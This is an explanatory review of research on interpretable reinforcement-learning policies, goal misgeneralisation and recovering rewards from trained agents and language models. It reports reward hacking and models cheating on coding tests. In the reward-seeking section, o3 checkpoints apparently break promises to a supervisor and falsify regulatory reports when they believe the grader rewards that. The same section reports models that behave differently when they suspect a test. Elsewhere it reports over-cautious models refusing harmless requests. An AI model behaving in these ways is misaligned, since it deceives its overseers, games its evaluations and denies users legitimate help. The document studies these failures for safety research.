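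Some practical tasks are simple as well. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) reduced a bridge maintenance policy to a single question with two possible answers. The reduced policy's average lifetime cost was 1,594, about 3% more than a neural network's 1,541. Many bridge owners would probably accept that increase for a rule they could write into a regulation.

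When a policy is simplified into a program, how much performance it loses depends on what the programming language allows. *DiPRL* (2026) warns that if the best strategy needs loops and the language has none, its method may produce a readable program that performs worse. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) proves that deeper programs make stronger scheduling policies, but limits programs to a depth of four because people struggle to read large ones.

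Language models have made it much easier to find good programs. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write Python controllers for six Atari games, using the positions and speeds of objects on the screen. After each game, the model revised the program based on what had happened. In Pong, one program moved the paddle towards the ball's current position and kept arriving late. The next version aimed for where the ball would be five steps later, and the score rose from −8 to 18 out of a possible 21. In three games the programs beat a standard neural-network method trained for 20 million steps, and in the other three they lost to it. The programs' scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best episode in each run, but readable programs clearly give up less performance than they did a few years ago.

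### Explaining a policy in words

A developer can also leave the network unchanged and use a decision tree to explain it. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, distilled a policy into a tree and had a language model explain the current action from the path of questions that led to it.

In a test of the explanations, 29 people watched an agent in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. The agent might search every room before clearing any rubble, or clear rubble as soon as it found some, and nobody told the participants which. They predicted its next action, read an explanation, and predicted again. The explanation came from the new method, a language model that saw examples of the agent's behaviour instead of the path, a template that put the path directly into words, or a human expert.

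With the new method, the odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high as with no explanation, which would take someone from 50% to 80%. The odds were 14 times as high as with the explanations based on examples and 18 times as high as with the template. People did about as well with the new method as with the expert's explanations.

The template result is a problem for structured policies. People seem to have done worse when the template gave them the tree's actual rules than when they had no explanation, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test that comparison. They did better when a language model turned the rules into something closer to an aim, such as "it is exploring before it clears rubble". So even if people can follow a rule by hand, they may predict better from a short description of its purpose.

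But people were poor judges of these explanations. They didn't significantly prefer the new method to the one based on examples, although the new method helped them far more, and they couldn't reliably spot false statements. The explanations also describe the tree, which may not choose actions for the same reasons as the network. This mismatch doesn't arise if the tree is itself the policy.

### Moving a wall in the corridor

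In the ten-cell corridor, the two constraints can select exactly the same policies. The ten goal rewards allowed 11 policies, all of the form "right up to cell k, left beyond it". A developer could get the same 11 by requiring a rule of that form and never mentioning goals. (A one-question tree that could also put left first would add nine more, including "go to the nearest wall".)

Suppose the agent's goal is cell 4, and its rule is to move right from cells 1 to 3 and left from cells 5 to 10. A builder then adds a door in each end wall, so that moving left from cell 1 leads to cell 10 and moving right from cell 10 leads to cell 1. The old rule still gets the agent to cell 4, but it takes six steps from cell 10, while the route through the door takes four. An agent that replans for the same goal will use the door.

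Then the builder adds a wall between cells 6 and 7. An agent that starts in cells 7 to 10 and follows the old rule walks left until it reaches the wall, then pushes against it forever. An agent that replans goes right, through the door, to cell 4, which takes seven steps from cell 7. Its new policy is to go right in cells 1 to 3 and 7 to 10, and left in cells 5 and 6. A rule with a single cut-off can't express this policy, so a developer who had required that form in advance would now reject the policy that works.

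The same thing happens with the other goals, so none of the 11 old policies is still optimal for the goal it used to serve. The altered building is again a corridor, with its cells in the order 7, 8, 9, 10, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, so the ten rewards again allow 11 policies. Only two of these, "left everywhere" and "right everywhere", were among the original 11, and they now serve different goals. Going left everywhere used to lead to cell 1 and now leads to cell 7.

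Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran a real version of this test. Their agent learned to reach a target in a maze by passing to the left of a wall. They then moved the wall so that only the right side was open. A new policy trained on a reward inferred from demonstrations consistently reached the target only if the reward depended on the state alone. Rewards that could also depend on actions had encoded the old route, so policies trained on them ran into the wall, as did a policy copied from the demonstrations.

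They also disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. When trained on the inferred state reward, the robot learned to crawl forward on its hind legs and scored 130. It scored −59 with the copied policy and 316 when trained on the true reward. So the reward transferred to the new body much better than the policy did, though far from perfectly.

In both experiments, the agent trained again after the change. A network that isn't retrained and doesn't plan for itself may keep following the old rule, even if a simple reward explained everything it did before. People tend to overlook this. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2021), Frost, Watkins and colleagues showed people videos of an agent that reliably reached its target from one room of a small grid. They then moved the agent to another room, where it usually failed, and asked people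 to pick its real behaviour from three videos. People who had seen only ordinary runs were right 4% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. One of the wrong videos showed an agent that succeeded, and many people seem to have assumed that an agent that does well in one place does well everywhere. People who had seen the agent start from many different places did better, but at 36% they were barely above chance. Each group had just ten people, so the exact figures mean little.

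### Do readable policies cope better with change?

Several studies found that policies written as programs cope with new situations better than neural networks do, which would weaken the case for simplifying the reward instead of the policy. Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined these results and found other explanations. In a racing game, programs finished laps on unfamiliar tracks where networks crashed, but the networks had learned to drive faster. When the reward favoured caution, most of the networks that could finish their training track could also finish the new ones. In several grid puzzles, networks coped with much larger grids once their input was limited to nearby cells, as the programs' input was.

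Some programs do adapt. Ahmed and colleagues wrote controllers for Flappy Bird, a game about steering a bird through gaps between pipes, and then changed the game's physics. The same programs still worked with stronger gravity, added drag and narrower gaps. For some other changes, refitting the numbers in the programs using the game's reward was enough. The programs failed when gravity was reversed, because their logic was now wrong.

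A program can also contain a planner. Rajabpour and colleagues used a language model to evolve a program for a maze with few walls, where "follow the right-hand wall" doesn't work. The result was breadth-first search, which explores outwards from the start until it finds the target. It works on a map of any size if the program can examine cells in any order. Such a program would find the door in the altered corridor. It is short and anyone can read it, but you have to do the search yourself to know which way it will turn, as you would with a simple reward.

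### Checking actions or checking aims

With a structured policy, an overseer can check every action in advance. If the door in the corridor leads through someone's flat, you can see from the old rule that the agent turns right in cell 1 and left in cell 10, so it never uses the door. You can't see this from the reward for cell 4, and an agent that plans for that reward will walk through the flat whenever that route is quicker.

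With a simple policy, you can predict the agent's action but not necessarily its result. For example, the rule "go left in cell 7" stops working if somebody builds a wall there. To check results, you also need an accurate model of the environment, which Bastani and colleagues had for Pong. With a simple reward, you can check whether the agent has the right aim, and that aim still applies after the building changes, but the agent may pursue it in ways you never considered.

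For a fixed, narrow task such as bridge maintenance, a structured policy seems better if it performs well enough. If the surroundings change often, a structured policy will need constant revision, and a simple reward is more useful. Even then, if a mistake in how the AI pursues its goal could do serious harm, it is safer to use a structured policy and keep revising it.

A developer can also simplify both, by training on a readable reward and requiring the resulting policy to fit in a short tree or program. If the environment changes, the developer retrains on the same reward and people check the new rules. A program that Ahmed and colleagues produced for a simulated humanoid shows why reading both the reward and the policy matters. It earned a respectable score even though the robot ended up about 44 centimetres behind where it started. The reward included points for every step the robot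 stayed up, so it could score well by standing still. A person could spot that by reading the reward, and the program would help them see how the robot did it. Simplifying both requires a task with a simple aim and a simple method, and few difficult tasks have both.

### Large language models

Structured policies don't scale to a whole language model. No short list of questions about the text so far could determine a useful next word. Kohler and colleagues found that even in games, the number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be. Zhang and colleagues' method needs inputs such as "room 3 is unexplored", and they don't expect it to work on raw images.

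Simplifying the reward is more likely to work than simplifying the policy, because the policy network can stay as large as it needs to be. So far, though, the rewards that people can read in full come from much simpler tasks.

For some tasks, the language model can write a program that serves as the policy. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) surveys many robot systems in which a model writes the controlling program instead of choosing each action. People can then read and test the program without understanding the model that wrote it. This suits repetitive tasks with clear inputs, but not a job like answering customers' letters, where every decision depends on free text. For that kind of job, a developer could still put a short program around the model, for example to block any payment above a fixed amount. That limit would be easy to check, but it wouldn't explain what the model does below it.

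## Can a simple reward fit the behaviour and still miss the real goal?

A network can pass the simple-reward requirement while pursuing a goal other than the one the reward describes. Several rewards may fit everything the network does, or a reward may fit only in the tested situations. A reward may also fit nearly all of the network's decisions but not the few that do harm.

### The friend who wants to be late

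In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether you can work out what people want from what they do, given that people make systematic mistakes. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward and p is the planner. The planner can be any rule that turns a reward into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. The pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

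Their first theorem is that any reward can explain any policy π. They prove it in one line by choosing a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. So if you assume nothing about the planner, you can't learn anything about someone's reward by watching them. They also use an earlier result to show that, whatever you then do on that person's behalf, your shortfall will be at least half the worst possible under some reward you can't rule out.

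An obvious remedy is Occam's razor, which would have you choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair. They found three "degenerate" pairs that this doesn't exclude. Applied to your friend, they are:

- He wants nothing, and his planner takes these roads whatever his reward is.
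- He wants only to take these particular roads (the copying reward), and always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.
- He hates taking these roads, and always chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three degenerate pairs are simple because each can be built from the shortest pair that explains the policy. Running the shortest pair's planner on its reward gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest pair.

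Requiring a simple reward doesn't rule out the opposite of the real one either. If your friend wants to be on time and plans well, his driving also fits the explanation that he wants to be late and always chooses the worst plan for being late. In code, the first explanation might be "the reward is minus the minutes late; maximise it" and the second "the reward is the minutes late; minimise it", which is, if anything, shorter.

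One critic replied that Occam's razor may be enough. Each degenerate pair contains the whole policy, so if the shortest way to write down the policy is as a sensible planner applied to the real reward, every degenerate pair must include that description and add something to it. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a pair that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. The critic also pointed out that the argument against Occam's razor would count against physics too, since you could explain any history by an empty beginning and a law that lists everything that happens next.

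A sensible pair of planner and reward contains information that the policy doesn't, because it also tells you which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. People also pay more for chocolate that tastes better. Only the first effect is a bias, but you can't tell that from the purchases alone. A program that outputs both the purchases and the mistakes should be longer than one that outputs only the purchases, unless there is a simple way to compute the mistakes from the purchases, and nobody has found one.

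This doesn't settle the question, since a simple way might exist, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible pairs are longer. But the critic's argument is weak against the reversed reward, which isn't built from a copy of the policy and can be as short as the real one.

### Fixing the planner in advance

The simple-reward requirement avoids all of these pairs, because the developer chooses the planner before looking at the policy. The requirement rules out planners that ignore or minimise their reward, and a weighted sum of five named features usually can't copy a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call commitments like this normative assumptions and argue that they are necessary.

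The developer is then assuming that the network plans in the chosen way, which may be false. On weekdays, your friend took the long road, and a penalty of at least 18 points for near misses explained that choice. But suppose he doesn't care about near misses and takes the long road because he wrongly believes the short one is jammed. A test that uses the true travel times will still find the penalty. Based on that penalty, you would expect him to drive carefully elsewhere, but he won't, and he will take the short road as soon as someone tells him it is clear.

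Watching him for more weekdays would only make you more confident in the penalty. Watching him in other cities might not help either, if he has wrong beliefs about those too. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that observing an agent across many tasks does not necessarily remove this kind of ambiguity. Even if the developer models the planner correctly, more than one reward may fit, as with the corridor policies that served two goals.

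### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end.

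On its training levels, "10 points for the coin" would explain this agent's behaviour very well. It is about as simple as a reward can be, and it is the reward used to train the agent. But "10 points for reaching the right-hand end" would explain the behaviour equally well. A developer whose reward class contains only the coin reward won't discover this, so developers should include rewards for the goals they fear as well as the goals they want.

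A good fit to some simple reward also doesn't show that the goal is the right one. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues used a class of rewards with one for each possible goal square, much like the rewards in the corridor. They calculated the probability that an agent's movements came from pursuing one of these rewards rather than from an arbitrary policy. The probability was 0.9999 both for an agent that followed the goal to its new position and for one that kept going to the old position. Only an agent that got lost when its starting point changed scored low, at 0.07.

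The agent's score can also misleadingly suggest partial success. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent still got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had moved, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident, and the small difference may just reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found similar errors in other games. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. Another agent, rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys, was trained where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. You couldn't have predicted this from the reward, which doesn't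 include keys.

More varied training often helps. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to scatter the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's usual location. You also have to suspect that the agent may be relying on location before you can use this remedy.

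### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers usually train language models in several stages with different objectives. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies what remains of the earlier stages, using small agents in mazes. In each stage, an agent learned to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one stage of training and 96 had two. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training.

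These agents were fairly consistent in choosing between two objects, although nothing in their training had taught them how to choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the difference between two scores determined the probability of each choice, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

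In unfamiliar mazes, a list of 24 numbers explained most of an agent's choices, but the agent's latest training reward didn't determine those numbers. Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Shape usually mattered more than colour.

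Brown and Young also built a method for predicting such preferences from the training history, which they call latent policy gradients. It replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of the numbers for its features, and each stage of training raises the value of that stage's goal towards a ceiling c. In a simplified version where the network learns all features equally fast, a completed stage changes the list of numbers w to

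w + φ (c − φ·w) / (φ·φ),

where φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature.

Suppose c is 4 and all the numbers start at 0. Training on red crosses raises "red" and "cross" to 2 each. A red ring is then already worth 2 because it is red, so training on red rings next raises "red" and "ring" by only 1 each. That leaves red at 3, cross at 2 and ring at 1, which makes a red ring worth 4 and a red cross worth 5. In a maze with both, this model predicts that the agent will go to the red cross about 73% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only red rings. If the developer tests the agent only in mazes where a red ring is the sole object, "reach the red ring" will fit its behaviour perfectly.

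The full method also estimates how quickly the network learns each feature and which features it confuses. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including some that had trained with irrelevant objects in the maze. It predicted preferences better than several alternatives, even when they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage and tested it on agents trained in two. A version that looked only at the last stage did worse, but one that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method.

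These results come from one kind of maze, one kind of network and one training run per agent, and nobody has shown that a few numbers could summarise a language model's goals in this way. But the results suggest that a developer should use the training history to decide which rival rewards to test. An agent's earlier goals are obvious candidates, and you can't find them by looking only at how the finished policy behaves on its final task.

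### A thousand exceptions in a million decisions

Suppose a simple reward correctly explains 99.9% of a network's decisions. Over a million decisions, that leaves 1,000 unexplained. These may not matter if they are minor slips scattered at random. But if one decision in 10,000 gives the network a chance to do something seriously harmful, it could do so all 100 times, and the reward could still explain 99.99% of its decisions.

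Exceptions also add up over long tasks. If a task takes 1,000 decisions and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being an exception, about 63% of tasks will contain at least one.

A soft-optimal planner predicts how common each kind of mistake should be, so a developer can't dismiss every exception as noise. With β at 0.1, your friend made a mistake that lost 7 points about a third of the time. A mistake that loses 200 points should happen only about once in 500 million decisions. A developer should therefore calculate how many points each exception loses, as well as counting the exceptions. Even one exception that loses a very large number of points is strong evidence that the reward or the planner is wrong. This check can't detect harms that the reward leaves out, because those harms don't lose any points.

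### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The CoinRun agent learned to go to a place where it usually found the reward. A language model might instead learn to produce whatever earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that does what they want for its own sake.

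Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and seeing whether its behaviour changes. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which the model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

The researchers train the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe the grader's preference as a fact. The documents never show an AI acting on that preference, so the model can't just copy the behaviour. The researchers don't put the preference in the prompt because a model may treat it as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated such a prompt as a test and wrote code in the style that users preferred, which tells you little about what it would do if it didn't think it was being tested.

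Changing one belief is not enough. If a model reads that graders like a certain coding style and starts to use it, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. So the researchers train two copies of the model. For one, the documents describe a grader that prefers style f and users who prefer the opposite. For the other, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

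(rate of f when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (rate of f when users prefer it and the grader doesn't).

A positive number means the model sides with the grader. The grader was also set against OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it pointed slightly more to the grader than to users, even for the version trained to please users. The researchers attribute this partly to that version's weak training and partly to the original model's existing lean towards the grader.

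They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences between the other parties changed much less.

A more serious test used a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the job and leaders who wanted honesty, and the other set swapped the two goals. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

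| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the job | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in a task where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

Suppose a developer had tested only the late copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty, using a reward with features for "job finished" and "promise kept". That copy kept its promise 91% of the time, so the developer would have inferred a large weight on keeping promises. Testing the other copy would have led to nearly the opposite conclusion. The model's apparent commitment to keeping promises depended largely on its beliefs about the grader.

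The measure also rose in models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to cheat in this way. On short tasks, its average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, up from 33 in the original model. In a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

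The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents and the training many times to get reliable results. If the method found no reward-seeking in a new model, it would therefore be hard to tell whether the model wasn't seeking reward or hadn't adopted the planted beliefs. And if future models can tell that someone has planted a belief, the method may stop working.

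### Training a policy to pass

When a policy fails the simple-reward requirement, the developer will probably change the training and try again. Suppose that, of 100 candidate policies, ten pursue the simple reward, five pursue something else but behave the same way in the tests, and 85 fail. Those five are 5% of the candidates but a third of the policies that pass. Repeating the tests doesn't help, because both kinds pass every time. Retraining may increase that share if training produces the right behaviour in the tests more easily than the right goal.

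Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call training ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation. A training method that could produce any of these policies may then produce one that pursues the wrong goal outside training, if the two goals lead to very different behaviour there.

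Friedl and colleagues apply this to training an AI system to answer questions honestly. The system may learn to report what it believes, or it may learn to predict what its evaluator will accept. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, these two strategies can lead to different answers on questions that the evaluator would get wrong. They conclude that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee honesty if it is indifferent between systems that do equally well in training. We can't infer from the theorem how often training goes wrong, and real training methods favour some solutions over others, sometimes including the right ones.

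Adding the simple-reward requirement to training doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a policy with the wrong goal fits the approved reward in every training situation. A developer can get better evidence by keeping some tests out of training and never adjusting the policy in response to them, because retraining whenever a policy fails one of these tests means training against them too.

### Testing in other environments

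One reply is to vary the environment until only one reward fits. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate two reasons why behaviour may not identify a reward. Sometimes two rewards that fit differ only in their units or by a constant, so they lead to the same behaviour in every environment and the difference doesn't matter. In other cases, they would lead to different behaviour in an environment the observer hasn't seen.

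In their example, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to square x. Its reward may come only from x, or it may also get a small reward from square y, which it passes through when that adds no steps. The observer can't tell which explanation is right from one environment. Suppose the observer then moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. If the agent goes to y, the observer learns that y has a reward and roughly how large it is.

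Amin and Singh proved that if you can choose any transition probabilities, you can find a reward over d states to within ε using a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε). In the first few environments, the agent chooses between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, so that you can find the states it likes most and least. In the rest, it chooses between staying in a state and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. By adjusting the odds, you can find the value of every state at once. With 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

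This is a very good result if the agent behaves optimally in every new environment and its reward stays the same. But a trained network may keep following its old rule when the walls move, and then you can't infer much about its goal from its behaviour. It may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. With a real system, nobody can rearrange the world at will, so Amin and Singh also studied an observer who can choose only from a limited set of environments. They found that always choosing the environment expected to rule out the most rewards is close to the best strategy.

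Højmark and colleagues used a similar kind of experiment. They changed what the model believed about its environment, which is often easier than changing the environment itself.

### Limiting the worst case

A developer could also test the worst shortfall instead of the average. The driver who goes into the river on one trip in ten thousand passes on average, but he loses about 74 points on that trip, so he would fail if the tolerance were 2 points on every trip. That trip is difficult to find, though, and the theorem prover that found the flaw in the small Pong tree had an exact model of the game.

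Researchers have done some work on limiting what an agent might do outside the situations where people have observed it. But Friedl and colleagues note that one such attempt from 2025 covers only proxy goals that stay correlated with the real objective when circumstances change. That excludes CoinRun, where moving the coin breaks the link between the coin and the right-hand end.

It may be easier to limit the harm each decision can do. With a £50 cap on each payment, for example, 1,000 unexplained payments cost at most £50,000, whatever the network's goal is. This is harder for an agent that writes software or gives advice, because no one can put a simple cap on the harm from a bad line of code.

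### Looking inside the network

The theorem about honesty covers only methods that depend on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out using evidence from a network's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues describe two examples from Anthropic. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that read the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. For Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Awareness of a grader doesn't prove that a model is seeking the grader's approval, but a developer could use this kind of evidence to choose which rival goals to test.

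Reading a goal from a network's internals can also give the wrong answer. The CoinRun agent had two parts: an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. This suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

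## What do rewards recovered from language models reveal?

Developers know which reward they trained a language model on, but the model may have learned to pursue something else, as the CoinRun agent did. Outsiders often don't know the training reward. Several groups have therefore tried to recover a reward from what a trained model writes or chooses.

A model's own log-probabilities are a reward that always fits its behaviour perfectly, but they are as hard to interpret as the model. Each research group therefore fits a reward from a smaller class. To judge the result, we can ask whether the researchers knew the true objective, whether the recovered reward predicted behaviour on new prompts, and how much behaviour it left unexplained.

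### Recovering a toxicity reward

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a reward they already knew from language models' outputs. They took models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters and trained a copy of each to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. To recover that reward, they compared a continuation of about 20 tokens from the trained copy with one from the original model for each prompt.

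Their reward class contains weighted sums,

R(o) = θ · φ(o),

where o is the continuation, θ is a list of weights, and φ(o) is the list of numbers with which the language model represents the text internally. This has the same form as a weighted sum of five named features, but there are far too many features to read and none of them has a name.

Bou and colleagues fit the weights with the Bradley–Terry model, treating the trained copy's continuation as preferred to the original model's. Many lists of weights fit about equally well, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights and narrows it as evidence comes in. They split the data into five rounds and started each later round from the previous round's distribution.

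They measured the remaining uncertainty by adding up the logarithms of the weights' variances, so a lower number means fewer lists of weights are still plausible. The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-1B. The last row is the AUROC, which here is the chance that the reward ranks a random harmless text above a random toxic one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

| Measure | Single round | Five rounds |
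|---|---|---|
| Remaining uncertainty | −196 | −897 |
| Pairs where the reward preferred the trained copy's text | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| AUROC for harmless against toxic text | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The extra rounds made the method much more certain of the weights, but no better at picking out the trained copy's text. The fall in uncertainty is also smaller than it looks, because it is spread across the 2,048 numbers this model uses to represent text. The typical uncertainty about each weight fell by only about 16%. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the evidence is used all at once or in five parts, so the extra certainty must come from additional data or from Bou and colleagues' approximation.

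The recovered reward got about a quarter of the pairs wrong. This is partly unavoidable. The original models wrote something toxic only about 12% to 26% of the time, even on high-risk prompts, so many pairs probably contained little toxicity to detect. A model with 8 billion parameters did slightly better, with 77% of pairs right. When Bou and colleagues repeated the exercise with a reward for helpfulness, about 73% were right for both model sizes.

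### Knowing when not to trust the recovered reward

A distribution over weights can also show where the recovered reward is unreliable. If plausible weights give a text conflicting scores, an auditor shouldn't rely on the recovered reward for that text. To test this, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts. The spread of plausible rewards identified the resulting texts with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for the average reward. The toxicity classifier performed close to chance.

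The spread also correlated almost perfectly (0.989) with how unusual a text was compared with the training data. Much of this is expected because a weighted sum multiplies any uncertainty about a weight by the feature's value, so a text with extreme features always gets an uncertain reward. The warning therefore detects unfamiliar text, but it would not detect a model that pursues a different goal on prompts that look ordinary.

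In their toughest test, Bou and colleagues trained the original model on the recovered reward, since training tends to exploit any errors in a reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to write fragments such as "Edit. And", which are nontoxic but make no sense. With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as when they trained on the real classifier. So for one narrow objective in small models, the method recovered a usable substitute for the classifier, but not one that people could interpret.

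### Recovering a reward and repairing it

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, allow a much richer class, which contains every reward that a network with 98 million parameters can compute. They assume that training turned the original model π₀ into the trained model π_E according to

π_E(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and β sets how far training moved the model. If the original model was equally likely to give two answers, and R/β is higher by 2 for one of them, the trained model is about 7.4 times as likely to give that one.

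Turning this into exact probabilities would require a sum over every possible answer. Beigi and colleagues avoid the sum by training the reward network to pick out the trained model's answer from five answers to the same prompt. The other four come from the original model. The network picks answer i with probability exp(Rᵢ) / Σ exp(Rⱼ). The researchers prove that the unknown sum and the original model's probabilities both cancel out. This training task determines the reward up to a harmless constant for each prompt.

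They tested the method on versions of Llama-2-7B trained with five known reward models. The recovered rewards agreed with the real ones on 84% to 88% of pairs of answers. The rank correlations were between 0.81 and 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the lowest correlation, but in the results it is the highest.)

Beigi and colleagues then trained new copies of the original model on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 compared their answers with those of the models they were meant to match, and preferred the new copies 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. The original model won only 18% of such comparisons. However, direct preference optimisation came closer to 50%, at 49.6%, without recovering a separate reward. The reason to recover a reward is therefore to inspect it, since a developer can copy the behaviour without one.

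To make theirs readable, Beigi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split it into contributions from separate features, as some developers do with the reward models they train on. They wanted to find the features behind reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward in ways its developers didn't intend. For each feature, they calculated

(average contribution on hacked answers − usual average) / usual standard deviation,

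and flagged features that added to the reward and scored above 2. Suppose a feature for repeating the question usually adds 0.10 points, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If it adds 0.30 points on hacked answers, it scores 4 and gets flagged.

In a model that had learned to pad its answers, 22 features were flagged. GPT-4o's descriptions of them fell into four groups: long-winded elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and padded lists. In an over-cautious model, 19 flagged features covered refusals, hedging and stock phrases about safety. Across three kinds of hacking, the flagged features' total contribution distinguished hacked from normal answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the reward the models had trained on.

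Finally, they retrained the models with a penalty on the flagged features. The table compares this with ordinary training and with InfoRM, which did best on these measures among the earlier defences they tested.

| Measure | Ordinary training | InfoRM | Penalty on flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the true reward | 3.52 | 3.95 | 4.38 |
| Gap between the flawed reward and the true one | 1.86 | 1.08 | 0.41 |
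| Refusals of harmless requests | 23.4% | 14.5% | 8.2% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 89.8% | 90.5% | 91.2% |

This is good evidence that an imperfect recovered reward can still be useful. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking, so somebody must already have noticed the problem. If nobody suspected that a model had a hidden goal, there would be no such examples.

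*The Alignment Auditor* and *IR³* both recover the reward from the difference between a trained model and the original, so they also miss behavior that training didn't change. Suppose the original model already recommended one company's products whenever it could, and it did so equally often after safety training. The recovered reward wouldn't reflect this behavior.

### Asking a model what it prefers

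Asking a language model to choose between outcomes is a way to look for its goals without an original model. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

They then gave each outcome x a utility with an average μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is

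Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average is 1 point higher and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

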